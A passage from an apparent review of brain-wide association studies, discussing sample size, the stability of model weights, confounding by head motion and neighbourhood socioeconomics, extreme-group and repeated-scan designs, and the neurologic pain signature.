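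Age could explain much of this result. Wang and colleagues adjusted for sex, height, weight and blood pressure, among other things, but deliberately did not adjust for age. They cite earlier work in which removing the effect of age brought the canonical correlations close to zero. White matter and mental speed both decline with age, and the tests with the most influence on the model included reaction time and a timed symbol-matching task. Five hundred people may be roughly the sample needed to detect this shared decline in later life. The study does not establish why the substance-use group had an advantage, but a difference in the groups' spread of ages could be part of the reason.

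### Predicting accurately

Accuracy keeps improving as samples grow well beyond the size needed to detect a prediction, as the scan-time formula implies. In the substance-use group that Wang and colleagues studied, increasing the sample from 487 to about 2,000 people raised the test correlation from 0.24 to 0.33, which nearly doubled the variance explained.

For clinical use, a patient's predicted score should also not depend on which volunteers were in the training sample. Sadil and Lindquist tested this by comparing predictions for the same people from models trained on different samples. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and values below 0.5 count as poor. With 100 people in training, agreement exceeded 0.5 for only 7 of 63 outcomes with the language task, and for none with most tasks. In UK Biobank, agreement did not exceed 0.5 for any outcome until the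 training samples had 10,000 people, and then it did for only 17 of 74. Sadil and Lindquist advise against any clinical use of models trained on tens of people.

The Human Connectome Project results may even be too favourable. Random samples of 100 drawn from fewer than 400 people share many participants, so models trained on them resemble one another more than models from separate studies would. The same problem affects the analyses of Spisak and Tervo-Clemmens, because both teams repeatedly drew their samples from one dataset.

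Rosenberg and Finn (2022), in *How to establish robust brain–behavior relationships without thousands of individuals*, argue that models should be tested on a different dataset, because sample size alone is not enough to judge whether a model will generalise and cross-validation is only a start. They recommend that laboratories publish their models with the weights fixed, so that others can test them on people scanned elsewhere, with different equipment and different tests of the same ability. Their example is a connectivity-based model of sustained attention that predicted attention in independent datasets and tracked changes in the same person's attention over minutes, days and months.

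They believe that samples in the tens or hundreds can produce models that pass such tests. The attention model supports this view, but it is only one example, and their article does not estimate how often small studies succeed. When Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues trained models on samples of 75 to predict a wide range of phenotypes, none of the 64 associations replicated.

Models from larger studies often lose accuracy in a new dataset too. *Choosing explanation over performance* trained models of intelligence on 610 people from the Human Connectome Project. Some brain networks predicted intelligence better than others, and this pattern held in 196 people withheld from the same project. Accuracy was substantially lower in two outside samples, probably in part because they used different intelligence tests and scanner tasks.

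*Limited generalizability of multivariate brain-based dimensions of child psychiatric symptoms* tested psychiatric symptoms in two more closely matched datasets. It used a form of CCA to link connectivity to attention problems, aggression and withdrawn behaviour in the ABCD data. The links held up in ABCD children who were not in the training data, but generalised poorly when the researchers applied the same weights to 2,043 ten-year-olds from a similar study in Rotterdam. Both studies used the same symptom questionnaire, and the scans were processed identically. Differences in age, questionnaire or software therefore cannot easily explain the poor generalisation.

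### Saying which brain features matter

Researchers often want to know which connections a successful model relies on, since this might help explain how the brain produces the trait. They can look at the model's weights, but these are much less stable than its predictions. If two connections vary almost identically across people, a model can put all the weight on either one or split it between them, and predict equally well. A small change in the sample can change how the weight is divided.

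In Sadil and Lindquist's UK Biobank analysis, the weights from samples of fewer than 1,000 people had a correlation below 0.2 with the weights from the full dataset. Even with 10,000 people, the agreement between samples did not reach 0.75, their mark for good reliability. They report in their results that 72% of outcomes passed 0.5 at that size, but in their discussion that none passed 0.4. Either way, repeating a study of a few hundred people would produce a quite different list of important connections.

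Helmer, Warrington and colleagues (2024), in *On the stability of canonical correlation analysis and partial least squares*, simulated data in which they knew the true weights. Published brain studies typically have about five people per feature, and at that ratio the estimated weights were often far from the true ones. In real data, about 1,000 people from the Human Connectome Project were too few to produce a stable pattern of features, but 20,000 from UK Biobank were enough.

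Wang and colleagues put the number much lower, at about 500. They found that the strongest loadings, the correlations between each original feature and the combined score, kept the same order in samples of that size or larger. But they averaged the loadings over 100 models before comparing them, whereas a single study of 500 people produces only one model, whose loadings carry the full sampling error. They had also compressed the data to 40 components, which leaves about 12 people per component and makes the problem easier than one with thousands of separate edges.

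In simulations by Helmer and colleagues, PLS often gave similar weights in different small samples even when those weights were far from the truth, so two laboratories could agree on a pattern and both be wrong. PLS favours combinations of features that vary a lot between people. In small samples, its weights therefore tend towards the main way in which brains differ, whether or not that difference is related to behaviour.

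Reproducibility also depends on the phenotype. *Comparing the stability and reproducibility of brain-behavior relationships* applied CCA and PLS to cortical thickness in more than 9,000 ABCD children. Both methods found a stable, reproducible pattern for cognitive tests. For the symptom questionnaire, the overall association was statistically significant, but the underlying pattern was not consistently stable or reproducible.

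Even a correct weight is easy to misread. An edge that reflects head motion and is unrelated to reasoning can get a large negative weight, because subtracting it removes motion from another edge that also contains a real signal. Rosenberg and Finn instead suggest "virtual lesions", in which the researcher removes a whole set of features, such as all the connections of one brain network, and measures how much accuracy falls. Groups of connections seem more dependable than single ones. In *Choosing explanation over performance*, the 1,000 connections that mattered most in the main sample also predicted intelligence better than random connections in the withheld participants. But a virtual lesion can miss a network whose information is duplicated elsewhere in the brain, because the remaining connections still carry that information.

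## Associations that replicate but reflect head motion or social circumstances

A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of a correlation but doesn't show what causes the correlation. A confounder is a third variable that affects both the brain measure and the phenotype and so creates or distorts a correlation between them. Suppose poor sleep weakens a brain connection and lowers scores on a reasoning test. Children with a weaker connection will then have lower scores on average, even if the connection has nothing to do with reasoning. Another team that scans thousands of children will find the same correlation, because some of its participants will have slept badly too.

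If the confounder is the only link between the two, the correlation it creates is a simple product:

r(brain, phenotype) = r(confounder, brain) × r(confounder, phenotype).

A confounder that correlates at 0.10 with an edge and 0.30 with a test score creates a correlation of 0.03 between the edge and the score. In a study of 100 people, the standard error is 0.10, and a correlation of 0.03 would be significant only about 6% of the time. With 10,000 people, the standard error is 0.01, so about 85% of studies would find the correlation significant, and a second study of that size would usually replicate it.

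The usual remedy is adjustment. Researchers remove from both measures whatever the confounder can predict, then correlate what remains:

adjusted r = (r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √[(1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)],

where x is the brain measure, y the phenotype and z the confounder. In the example, the numerator is 0.03 − 0.03, and the correlation disappears. But this requires an accurate measure of the confounder. If half of the variance in that measure is noise, adjustment removes only about half of the spurious correlation.

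### Head motion

Head movements of less than a millimetre can make distant brain regions look less connected in a functional scan and nearby regions look more connected, especially in the default mode network. *Motion impact score for detecting spurious brain-behavior associations* (Kay, Montez and colleagues, 2025) describes how some early autism researchers mistook the effects of their autistic participants' greater movement for evidence that autism weakens long-distance connections.

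Some people consistently move their heads more than others in the scanner, so the effect of motion doesn't average out in a large sample. Children with attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) move more than other children. In healthy adults, *Individual Differences in Impulsivity Predict Head Motion during Magnetic Resonance Imaging* put the reliability of head motion at 0.83, higher than that of many behavioural tasks used as phenotypes.

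Kay and colleagues examined 45 traits in 7,270 ABCD children and found that 39 correlated significantly with head motion. The strongest correlation was −0.12, for a test of reasoning with visual patterns. Even after standard cleaning, the largest correlation between motion and an edge was 0.10, while the largest between any of the 45 traits and an edge was 0.06, for parental income.

By the product rule, correlations of 0.12 and 0.10 would create a spurious correlation of only 0.012, and adjusting for each child's average motion would remove it. But motion affects scans in complicated, nonlinear ways, so this adjustment can leave some of the distortion behind. To detect it, Kay and colleagues devised a motion impact score, which uses the fact that traits are stable during a scan while movement varies from second to second:

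1. Divide each child's scan into a high-motion half and a low-motion half, and compute connectivity in each.
2. Adjust both for differences in motion between children, then subtract one from the other. A child's reasoning ability is the same in both halves, so its true link with connectivity should cancel out.
3. Test whether the remaining difference is related to the trait. If it is, motion has affected the trait's apparent link with the brain.
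4. Combine the results across edges and compare them with results from shuffled scan data to see whether the effect is larger than chance would produce.

Head motion has inflated a trait's link with connectivity if the motion effect has the same sign as the link, and has hidden part of the link if the signs differ. Both problems can affect the same trait, in different brain networks.

| Images discarded | Children excluded for too little remaining data | Traits with inflated links | Traits with partly hidden links |
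|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 19 of 45 | 17 of 45 |
| Movement above 0.2 mm | 11% | 1 of 45 | 17 of 45 |
| Movement above 0.1 mm | 36% | No further reduction | 9 of 45 |

All the analyses adjusted for average head motion, but when no images were discarded, motion still significantly inflated the links between the brain and 42% of the traits. These included all five physical traits, such as height and body mass index. Discarding images with more than 0.2 mm of movement reduced the number of affected traits to one, no more than chance would produce in 45 tests. The stricter limit also shifted the sample from a small majority of boys to a small majority of girls. Kay and colleagues recommend 0.2 mm as a reasonable compromise.

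Checking whether a trait correlates with motion cannot replace the score, because the size of that correlation did not predict which links were inflated (r = −0.05). The score also needs a large sample. With 5,000 children, it detected the inflated links with body mass index 88% of the time, but the partly hidden links with reasoning only 55% of the time. If the score shows no effect of motion in a small study, that is weak evidence that there was none. The subtraction also cancels anything that stays constant through the scan, so the score cannot detect a lasting brain difference between restless and calm children.

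Head motion is unlikely to explain most of the ABCD correlations in the 2022 analysis, which discarded images with more than 0.08 mm of movement. Social circumstances are harder to rule out, because researchers cannot remove their effects by discarding images.

### Neighbourhood conditions and the brain

Marek and colleagues found signs of social confounding in 2022. When they adjusted for sociodemographic variables, the strongest 1% of correlations fell by 0.014, nearly a quarter of the 0.06 cut-off for that group.

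In 2015, Smith and colleagues reported a pattern in the Human Connectome Project that linked brain connectivity to demographics and behaviour. *The positive–negative mode link between brain connectivity, demographics and behaviour* replicated it in the ABCD data, in a preregistered analysis. People at one end of the pattern tended to have good working memory, but also parents with more education and higher incomes. Conduct problems and ADHD symptoms were more common at the other end. Smith and colleagues suggested that the pattern might reflect general intelligence. It might also reflect family advantage, and replicating the pattern doesn't help decide between these explanations.

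Marek, Donohue and colleagues (2026), in *Patterns of brain-wide associations reflect socioeconomics*, compared the two explanations. They related connectivity and cortical thickness to 649 variables in 2,316 ABCD children, then repeated the analysis in a matched group of 2,263. The variables covered 12 categories, including cognition, mental health, parenting, screen time and socioeconomic conditions. The main socioeconomic measure was the social and economic part of the Child Opportunity Index, which rates the area where a child lives. They again measured cognitive ability with the NIH Toolbox total score, which they call IQ.

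They also made a brain map for each variable, showing where its associations were strong or weak. Correlating two maps shows whether their variables are linked to the same parts of the brain.

| Variable | Strongest correlation with an edge | Rank among 649 variables | Similarity of its map to the neighbourhood map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood opportunity | 0.24 | 1 | – |
| Sleep duration | 0.19 | 14 | 0.86 |
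| Screen time (less) | 0.17 | 32 | 0.80 |
| Cognitive ability | 0.16 | 59 | 0.72 |
| Emotional and behavioural problems | about 0.10 | – | 0.29, not significant |

Of the 40 variables most strongly linked to connectivity, 37 were socioeconomic, and the count was the same in the second group. Many of them measure nearly the same thing, so these are not 37 separate findings. The maps for neighbourhood opportunity and cognitive ability had a similarity of 0.72. The two measures had a correlation of 0.31 in these children, so noise alone would make their maps somewhat alike, but with a similarity of only about 0.31.

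A model combining many brain connections predicted neighbourhood opportunity scores with a correlation of 0.40, which means the scans could predict 16% of the variance in those scores. *IQ's link to brain structure, function in children may be a mirage* (Mesa, 2026) reverses this, reporting that socioeconomics accounts for 16% of the variance in connectivity. Neighbourhoods could explain much less of the total variation between brains.

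The neighbourhood associations were strongest in regions that handle movement, vision and hearing, and weakest in the frontoparietal network, which is active during difficult reasoning. The map of cognitive ability was also concentrated in motor and sensory regions, which is odd if the map shows the brain basis of intelligence.

The team extracted the main component shared by all 649 maps, which was almost identical to the neighbourhood map (correlation 0.97), and compared it with maps from other kinds of research. It resembled maps of the effects of stimulant medication (0.49), sleepiness (0.44) and the density of receptors for norepinephrine, a chemical involved in alertness (0.34). It correlated slightly negatively with maps of brain activity during reasoning and working memory tasks. The researchers concluded that poorer neighbourhoods probably affect children's brains through lost sleep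 and stress. These comparisons are indirect evidence, because two processes can involve the same regions without one causing the other.

### Separating neighbourhood from cognition

The strongest correlation between any edge and neighbourhood opportunity was 0.24, and neighbourhood opportunity had a correlation of 0.31 with cognitive ability. If neighbourhood opportunity were the only link between that edge and cognitive ability, the two would have a correlation of about 0.07 (0.24 × 0.31). The strongest correlation between any edge and cognitive ability was 0.16, so neighbourhood opportunity, as measured, can account for at most about half of it.

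In one of several tests for confounding, Marek, Donohue and colleagues adjusted for neighbourhood opportunity. After the adjustment, 95% of the single-feature associations with cognitive ability were weaker, and about 70% were no longer significant. The cognitive ability map's similarity to the stimulant map fell from 0.42 to −0.08, while its similarity to the map of reasoning tasks rose slightly, from −0.04 to 0.16.

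Models that combined many connections predicted cognitive ability less accurately after adjustment for neighbourhood opportunity. The correlation between predicted and actual ability fell from 0.36 to 0.23, so the variance explained fell from 13% to 5%. Adjusting for cognitive ability had less effect on predictions of neighbourhood opportunity, for which the correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.31.

The team also tested the models on small groups of children in whom neighbourhood and cognitive ability happened to be uncorrelated. Accuracy was 0.30 for neighbourhood and 0.24 for cognitive ability. A model that had learned only about neighbourhoods should have failed to predict cognitive ability in these groups.

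The results for cognitive ability looked much worse when the researchers changed who was in the training sample. They trained models on 579 children at a time and tested them on children from the full range of neighbourhoods, keeping the spread of cognitive scores the same.

| Children in the training sample | Accuracy for cognitive ability |
|---|---|
| All neighbourhoods | 0.30 |
| High-opportunity neighbourhoods only | 0.01 |
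| Low-opportunity neighbourhoods only | 0.30 |

In samples from high-opportunity areas, neighbourhood opportunity and cognitive ability were almost unrelated, so a model could not use one as a stand-in for the other. Marek, Donohue and colleagues call using such a stand-in "shortcut learning". As further evidence of it, they found that models trained to predict cognitive ability were better at predicting neighbourhood opportunity than cognitive ability.

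The low-opportunity models succeeded even though those children also came from a restricted range of neighbourhoods, which complicates this explanation. Those models may have succeeded because neighbourhood scores had a longer tail at the bottom, which could have left more variation in the low-opportunity group. The researchers themselves suggest that the link between brain and cognitive ability changes with social background.

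Press reports overstated the effect of adjustment. Mesa writes that it "eliminated" the link between IQ and brain organisation, and Scientific American's *Children’s zip codes change their brains* reports that the associations "disappeared". The near-zero results come from models trained on about 500 to 600 children, while models trained on almost four times as many had an adjusted accuracy of 0.23, clearly above zero. Other ABCD research also found links that remain after adjustment. According to the review *From school climate to brain development*, stronger connectivity between the frontoparietal network and the striatum, a deep structure involved in learning and reward, was associated with better school performance over time after researchers controlled for socioeconomic status.

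### Models that fail for some people

A model that relies on social background will make systematic errors for people whose background doesn't match their score, even if its average accuracy is good. Greene and colleagues (2022), in *Brain–phenotype models fail for individuals who defy sample stereotypes*, trained models to tell high scorers from low scorers on cognitive tests. The models repeatedly misclassified the same people, who tended not to fit the typical profile of high or low scorers in the sample. For example, if most high scorers come from well-off families, a model may mistake a high scorer from a poor family for a low scorer.

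In *Cross-ethnicity/race generalization failure of behavioral prediction from resting-state functional connectivity*, Li and colleagues (2022) found that models trained mostly on white Americans generally made larger errors for African Americans. Training only on African Americans improved the predictions for them but did not close the gap, so the make-up of the training sample does not fully explain it.

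In the 2026 study, models trained on high-opportunity ABCD children also failed in adults from the Human Connectome Project, with an accuracy of 0.03. Adding children from poorer areas to the training sample raised the accuracy to about 0.20. In contrast, models trained on girls and tested on boys were about as accurate (0.31) as models trained on boys and tested on girls (0.29). Balancing a sample by sex therefore doesn't ensure that the model will work well for other groups.

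### When adjustment removes a real effect

Adjusting for social background is correct if background affects the brain and test scores separately. But a poor neighbourhood might change the brain in a way that lowers test scores, and adjustment would then remove part of the brain difference's effect. Sripada, Angstadt and colleagues (2021) favour this interpretation in *Brain-wide functional connectivity patterns support general cognitive ability*, arguing that connectivity mediates the effects of socioeconomic status in young people.

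A hypothetical example shows how similar the two cases can look. Suppose neighbourhood affects test scores only through some brain state, such as chronic tiredness. Neighbourhood has a correlation of 0.6 with the brain state, and the brain state has a correlation of 0.5 with test scores. An edge measures the state imperfectly, with a correlation of 0.4. Multiplying along the chain gives:

- neighbourhood and test scores: 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30
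- edge and neighbourhood: 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24
- edge and test scores: 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20

Adjusting for neighbourhood lowers the last correlation by roughly a third, from 0.20 to about 0.14, even though the edge reflects a real cause of the test scores. The edge also predicts neighbourhood better than it predicts test scores, which looks like shortcut learning. Both results resemble those in the ABCD data. The failure of the high-opportunity models is harder to explain this way, although 579 children may be too few to train a model on the weaker signal that remains.

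The team's explanation is partly a causal chain of this kind. In the abstract of their 2025 preprint, they wrote that socioeconomics "can only indirectly affect the brain" and proposed sleep and stress as the route. If tiredness lowers children's test scores, the scans have detected a real influence on those scores, but not a fixed difference in intelligence.

Genes could also affect all three variables, because parents pass on genes that influence their children's brains and test scores, and the same genes may have influenced the parents' education, income and choice of neighbourhood. Torkel Klingberg, a neuroscientist at the Karolinska Institute, told Scientific American that firm conclusions require accounting for genetics. Marek replied that when the team did the analysis, the ABCD dataset did not include polygenic scores, which estimate a person's genetic predisposition to a trait. The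 team did vary the genetic ancestry of the training sample, and their models of neighbourhood opportunity worked about equally well. But ancestry describes the populations a person descends from, so controlling for it does not account for most genetic differences between families.

Russ Poldrack, a psychologist at Stanford, asked in Mesa's article whether the scans reflect a passing state or lasting development. Connectivity varies from day to day, and it was more strongly linked to neighbourhood than cortical thickness was, which suggests that part of the effect is temporary. When Poldrack scanned his own brain repeatedly over a year, the largest changes were also in motor and sensory regions, and they depended on whether he had drunk coffee. Marek, Donohue and colleagues accept that their correlations cannot establish cause, and call for trials that improve children's sleep or reduce their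 stress and follow the same children over time.

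## Study designs that need fewer participants

The correlation between age and grey matter depends on both how much grey matter people lose each year and the range of ages researchers scan. A study of people aged 60 to 62 would find almost no correlation, because the loss over two years is small compared with the ordinary variation between brains. A study of people aged 20 to 80 would find a much stronger correlation.

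Suppose a brain measure y changes by β for each unit of a trait x, with random scatter around the line:

y = a + βx + ε.

If σₓ is the standard deviation of the trait in the sample and σ_ε that of the scatter, the correlation is

r = βσₓ / √(β²σₓ² + σ_ε²).

When r is small, it is close to βσₓ/σ_ε, so doubling the trait's standard deviation (σₓ) nearly doubles the correlation and cuts the required sample by almost three quarters.

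### Sampling the extremes

Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues (2024), in *Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies*, tested how study design affects effect size, using 63 datasets with 77,695 scans from 60,900 cognitively normal people. They measured effect size with the robust effect size index, which is half of Cohen's d in simple cases and therefore close to r when effects are small. The effect size for the association between age and total grey-matter volume rose by about 0.1 for each one-year increase in the standard deviation of participants' ages.

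They then treated 29,031 UK Biobank scans as a population and drew samples with three age distributions. Bell-shaped samples had most people in the middle of the age range, uniform samples had equal numbers at every age, and U-shaped samples had most people near the ends. The effect in U-shaped samples was 60% larger than in bell-shaped ones and 27% larger than in uniform ones. Reaching 80% replicability, meaning an 80% chance that two independent studies would both find a significant link, took about 200 people with bell-shaped sampling and fewer than 100 with U-shaped sampling. The formula gives a similar result, 200 / 1.6² = 78.

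Both numbers are low because age has an unusually strong link with grey matter. The ABCD data are a better guide to BWAS. Kang and colleagues used them to relate brain volume, cortical thickness and connectivity to cognitive scores, symptoms, body mass index, birth weight and handedness. U-shaped sampling increased 72% of the effects. For more than half of the associations, the effect grew at least 1.4-fold and the sample needed for 80% replicability fell at least 1.8-fold. With a 1.4-fold increase, a correlation of 0.06 would rise to 0.084, and the sample needed for 80% power would fall from 2,200 people to about 1,100.

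The gain over ordinary recruitment is probably smaller, because the comparison was with bell-shaped samples. Their scores clustered around the middle, so they probably varied less than the scores of a random sample of the same children would.

Researchers rarely know people's scores in advance, so they usually give a large group a cheap test, perhaps online, and then scan only the highest and lowest scorers. The table shows how much scanning this would save for a trait that follows a bell curve and correlates at 0.06 with a brain measure in the whole population, at 80% power and p < 0.05.

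| Group scanned | Correlation in that group | People tested | People scanned | Scanning cost at $1,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.06 | 2,200 | 2,200 | $2.2 million |
| Top and bottom 25% | 0.08 | 2,340 | 1,170 | $1.2 million |
| Top and bottom 10% | 0.11 | 3,400 | 670 | $0.7 million |
| Top and bottom 5% | 0.125 | 5,000 | 500 | $0.5 million |

Scanning only the outer 5% instead of the outer 10% saves 170 scans but requires testing 1,600 more people, so it is worthwhile only if the test is very cheap.

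*How to Enhance the Power to Detect Brain–Behavior Correlations With Limited Resources* notes that the first phase can also reveal a poor test before anyone pays for a scan. One of its examples is the Thatcher illusion, in which upside-down eyes and mouth look grotesque in an upright face but almost normal when the whole face is inverted. Like the flanker effect, the illusion was robust across a group of 36 observers but was a poor measure of how they differed. Researchers who scanned only the highest and lowest scorers on such a measure would mostly be scanning people with extreme measurement errors.

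### The costs of extreme sampling

A correlation from an extreme sample is larger than the correlation in the population. In the last row of the table, the brain measure explains 1.6% of the variance among the people scanned but 0.36% in the population. Researchers can correct for this by weighting each person by the inverse of their probability of selection. If a study scans all of the highest scorers and one in ten of the average ones, each average scorer gets ten times the weight of a top scorer. This correction fails if nobody from the middle was scanned. Researchers then have to assume the relation is linear and convert the correlation with the formula.

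Sampling only the two extremes of a trait can miss a relation that is not linear. If a brain connection were strongest in people with moderate anxiety and weak in both very calm and very anxious people, a study of the extremes would find no difference between them. Kang and colleagues suggest uniform sampling where researchers suspect a curve like this. It has somewhat less statistical power but includes people across the whole range.

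Extreme sampling also strengthens associations that come from confounders. Cognitive ability and neighbourhood opportunity had a correlation of 0.31 in the ABCD data. Children in the top and bottom 10% for cognitive ability would therefore differ by about 1.1 standard deviations in neighbourhood opportunity, and a brain connection related only to neighbourhood would also differ between the groups. Researchers can prevent this by selecting on several variables at once, for example by choosing high and low scorers from the same kinds of neighbourhood. They would have to test more people to find enough who qualify, and a sample tailored to one trait is less useful for studying others.

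### Why repeated scans can weaken an effect

Studies of age and total grey matter can get much more from each participant by scanning the same people again a few years later. Among the 63 datasets, the average effect was 0.39 in longitudinal studies, which scan people repeatedly, and 0.08 in studies with one scan per person, after adjustment for the ages sampled. In data from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, a second scan raised the effect by 156%, and further scans added little. People differ greatly in brain size for reasons unrelated to age, and comparing each person with their own earlier scan removes those differences.

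In the ABCD data, however, adding later visits often made the links with brain structure weaker. The usual statistical models assume that two associations are equally strong:

- **Between people:** whether children with higher vocabulary scores have more grey matter than other children.
- **Within a person:** whether a child's grey matter increases when that child's vocabulary score does.

A child might score lower at the second visit because of a bad night's sleep, the time of day or chance. Grey-matter volume doesn't follow these changes, so the within-person association is close to zero even if the between-person one is real. A model with a single slope averages the two. For two visits per person, the usual weighting is

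slope = (w_b β_b + w_w β_w) / (w_b + w_w), with w_b = V_b / (1 + ρ) and w_w = V_w / (1 − ρ).

β_b and β_w are the slopes between and within people. V_b is the variance of people's average trait scores, V_w is the variance of their scores around their own averages, and ρ is the correlation between the two brain measurements after accounting for the trait. If the brain measure is very stable, 1 − ρ is tiny and the within-person slope gets a very large weight.

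For example, if a trait has a correlation of 0.7 between visits, V_b is 0.85 and V_w is 0.15. If ρ is 0.95, as might be the case for brain volume, and the slope is 0.10 between people and zero within them, the between-person slope gets only 13% of the weight and the combined slope is 0.013. Even after allowing for the greater precision of two visits, the standardised effect is about 0.03, compared with 0.085 from a single visit, so doubling the number of scans makes the link harder to detect.

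Kang and colleagues recommend estimating the two slopes separately, by entering each child's first score and the change since then as different variables. In the ABCD data, this largely restored the between-person effects, making them similar to those from a single visit. For brain structure, the second scan therefore added little to the comparison between children, but it did allow researchers to study change. The problem affected connectivity less. Connectivity and test scores both vary with sleep and time of day, so they can rise and fall together within a child.

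### Changing the brain or its state

Researchers can also produce larger differences than those they would find between volunteers. A task or drug can change brain activity substantially within minutes, and a lesion can abolish a function. Marek and colleagues recommend that neuroscientists favour within-person studies over comparisons between people, and interventions such as medication, therapy, brain stimulation or surgery over observation.

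Part of the advantage comes from comparing people with themselves, as task studies do. Suppose a drug strengthens a connection by 0.3 standard deviations. Comparing a treated group with an untreated one would take about 350 people for 80% power. If each person were instead scanned both with and without the drug, the standard deviation of the change would be √[2(1 − ρ)] times that of a single measurement, where ρ is now the correlation between the two scans. With ρ = 0.8, about 35 people would be enough. Connectivity is that repeatable only with long scans. With the 0.48 found in the ABCD data, the study would need about 90 people.

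Randomly assigning the drug, or the order of drug and placebo, also guards against confounding. For example, family income cannot explain why the same person's brain connections differ between a scan on the drug and a scan on placebo. Lesion studies lack this protection because strokes do not occur at random, but the damage is often large enough to make an effect obvious in a few patients.

### The pain signature

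The neurologic pain signature, a model that predicts pain from brain activity, was trained on about 20 people and has worked in hundreds of others. Spisak and colleagues cite it as evidence that small samples can be enough to predict a person's changing state. To create it, researchers applied heat to volunteers at four intensities, from harmless warmth to the most pain each would tolerate. They averaged each person's brain activity and pain ratings at each intensity, then used regression on the principal components of the activity to predict the ratings. This produced a map of weights across the brain, and the signature's response in a new scan is the weighted sum of the activity in all the voxels.

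*Placebo Effects on the Neurologic Pain Signature* (Zunhammer, Bingel and Wager, 2018) applied the fixed weights to 603 healthy people from 20 other studies. The signature's response to pain was positive in 95% of them. The effect size (Hedges' g, which is Cohen's d corrected for small samples) was 2.30, so the average response was more than twice its standard deviation. By comparison, more than 99% of the psychological effects that Noble and colleagues estimated were below 0.2.

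That number comes from an easy comparison, between a painful stimulus and a baseline without pain, which many brain responses would distinguish. The evidence from harder comparisons is mixed. According to *Distinct Brain Systems Mediate the Effects of Nociceptive Input and Self-Regulation*, the signature distinguished pain from harmless warmth, anticipation of pain, memories of pain and images related to social rejection in 90% to 100% of individuals across four studies. But a strong response doesn't prove that someone is in pain, because *Investigating the specificity of the neurologic pain signature against breathlessness* found that the signature also responded clearly to breathlessness (d = 0.90) and to a finger movement task (d = 1.44) in 40 people.

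Han, Ashar and colleagues (2022), in *Effect sizes and test-retest reliability of the fMRI-based neurologic pain signature*, tested the signature within and between people. They used 15,940 single-trial images from 295 people in eight studies.

| Comparison | Effect size (d) | Studies with a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| Within a person: stronger response on trials that hurt more | 1.45 | 8 of 8 |
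| Between people: stronger average response in people who report more pain | 0.49 | 1 of 8 |

The within-person figure measures how consistent the link was across people. The correlations themselves averaged between 0.14 and 0.35, depending on the study, so the signature explained at most about 12% of the variation in a typical person's ratings. But the correlations were positive in nearly everyone, so a study would need only six or seven people to detect the link.

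Han and colleagues estimated the between-person correlation at about 0.20, which takes nearly 200 people to detect with 80% power. The eight studies averaged 37 people, and each had about a 22% chance of detecting the correlation, so we would expect one or two significant results if the true correlation were 0.20. The only study that detected it had 17 participants, and its researchers had adjusted the heat to each person.

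Measurement noise explains little of the gap between the two comparisons. Within a single session, reliability was 0.84 for the signature and 0.92 for the pain ratings. By the attenuation formula, perfect measurement would raise the correlation from 0.20 only to about 0.23. Han and colleagues think different things drive the two measures. When the heat changes from one trial to the next, the signature and the ratings both change with it. Most of the studies gave everyone the same temperatures, so the heat could not explain why some people reported more pain than others. Some people may be stoical and others expressive, and the signature varies with breathing, heart rate and head movement. *Dissociation between individual differences in self-reported pain intensity* (Hoeppli, Nahman-Averbuch and colleagues, 2022) also describes a mismatch between how much pain people report and how active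 their brains are.

The reliability of 0.84 also depended on the number of trials and the baseline. Han and colleagues averaged about 70 trials per person, and found that at least 60 were necessary for excellent reliability. Reliability was 0.74 over about five days with 30 trials, and 0.46 over a month with five trials. It fell from 0.81 to 0.25 when they measured the response to strong heat relative to milder heat instead of a resting baseline. Subtracting one condition from a similar one removed most of the stable differences between people, as it did in the flanker task.

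### When interventions have small effects

An intervention does not guarantee a large effect. In the 20 placebo studies, sham treatments reduced people's pain ratings by 0.66 standard deviations but the signature's response by only 0.08. Even if each person served as their own comparison, detecting an effect of 0.08 with 80% power would take more than 1,200 people. The change in the signature was significant in only 3 of the 20 studies, and Zunhammer and colleagues needed to pool them to detect it. The large difference between the two effects suggests that placebos relieve pain mainly through processes the signature does not measure.

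Drug studies can also give uncertain results. The opioid remifentanil substantially reduces the signature's response to painful heat. In the breathlessness research, the signature's response to breathlessness was about two thirds lower with remifentanil than with saline, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.06) with only 19 participants. A study of that size has only about a 50% chance of detecting an effect this large (d = 0.47).

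### Scanning a few people many times

Some researchers scan one person dozens of times, so that the sample consists of sessions instead of people. *Longitudinal single-subject neuroimaging study* related one person's brain connectivity to daily factors such as sleep and physical activity. With 100 sessions, the standard error of a correlation is about 0.10, as it would be with 100 people, although it is larger if neighbouring days resemble each other. The results from one person might not hold for anyone else.

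Repeating the study in a few more people helps a lot. If five people chosen at random all clearly show an effect, researchers can be 95% confident that at least 55% of the population has it, assuming the test never gives a false positive. Rosenberg and Finn point to three studies, with 19 participants in total, that changed how neuroscientists think about the brain. Small studies like these work best for features that most brains share.

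*Balancing scale and depth* lists brain lesions, rare genetic disorders and neurosurgery among the situations in which researchers have to study a single person. Han and colleagues describe a person who could not feel pain because of a mutation in a single gene. Capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies hot, increases sensitivity to pain, and the signature responded to this increase in healthy people but not in that person. Preregistering such a study can stop researchers from choosing a flattering analysis after seeing the data, but it cannot show how common the result is.

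Gratton, Nelson and Gordon (2022), in *Brain-behavior correlations*, write that researchers can get reliable findings either by recruiting enough people to detect small effects or by using focused studies to make the effects larger. The two approaches can also be combined. *Using precision approaches to improve brain-behavior prediction* proposes collecting much more data from each person to reduce noise, and tailoring experiments to the individual to strengthen the signal. Researchers could then compare these better measurements between people.

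Finn argued in The Transmitter that the choice of task in the scanner could do the same, and that moving entirely to enormous samples would discourage people from inventing new tasks. The Human Connectome Project results give limited support to the first claim, since most task measures had no stronger links with behaviour than resting scans did. Those were standard tasks, though, and a task designed to bring out differences between people might do better. *Beyond increasing sample sizes* (2025) also recommends making effects larger, for instance by using theory to choose an imaging measure that suits the trait. According to the paper, most studies of differences between people will still need at least hundreds of participants.

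### Why people differ from one another

Like brain mapping, within-person experiments cannot by themselves explain why people differ. If a sleepless night slows everyone's reactions, then sleep affects reaction speed, but the fastest person in the group may have been born with quick reactions.

Lesion studies have a similar limit. If damage to a region destroys the ability to recognise faces, the region is necessary for that ability, but ordinary differences in its size or activity may be unrelated to why some healthy people recognise faces better than others. Many influences that BWAS researchers care about, such as genes or ten years in a poor neighbourhood, are also impossible or unethical to impose on volunteers in an experiment.

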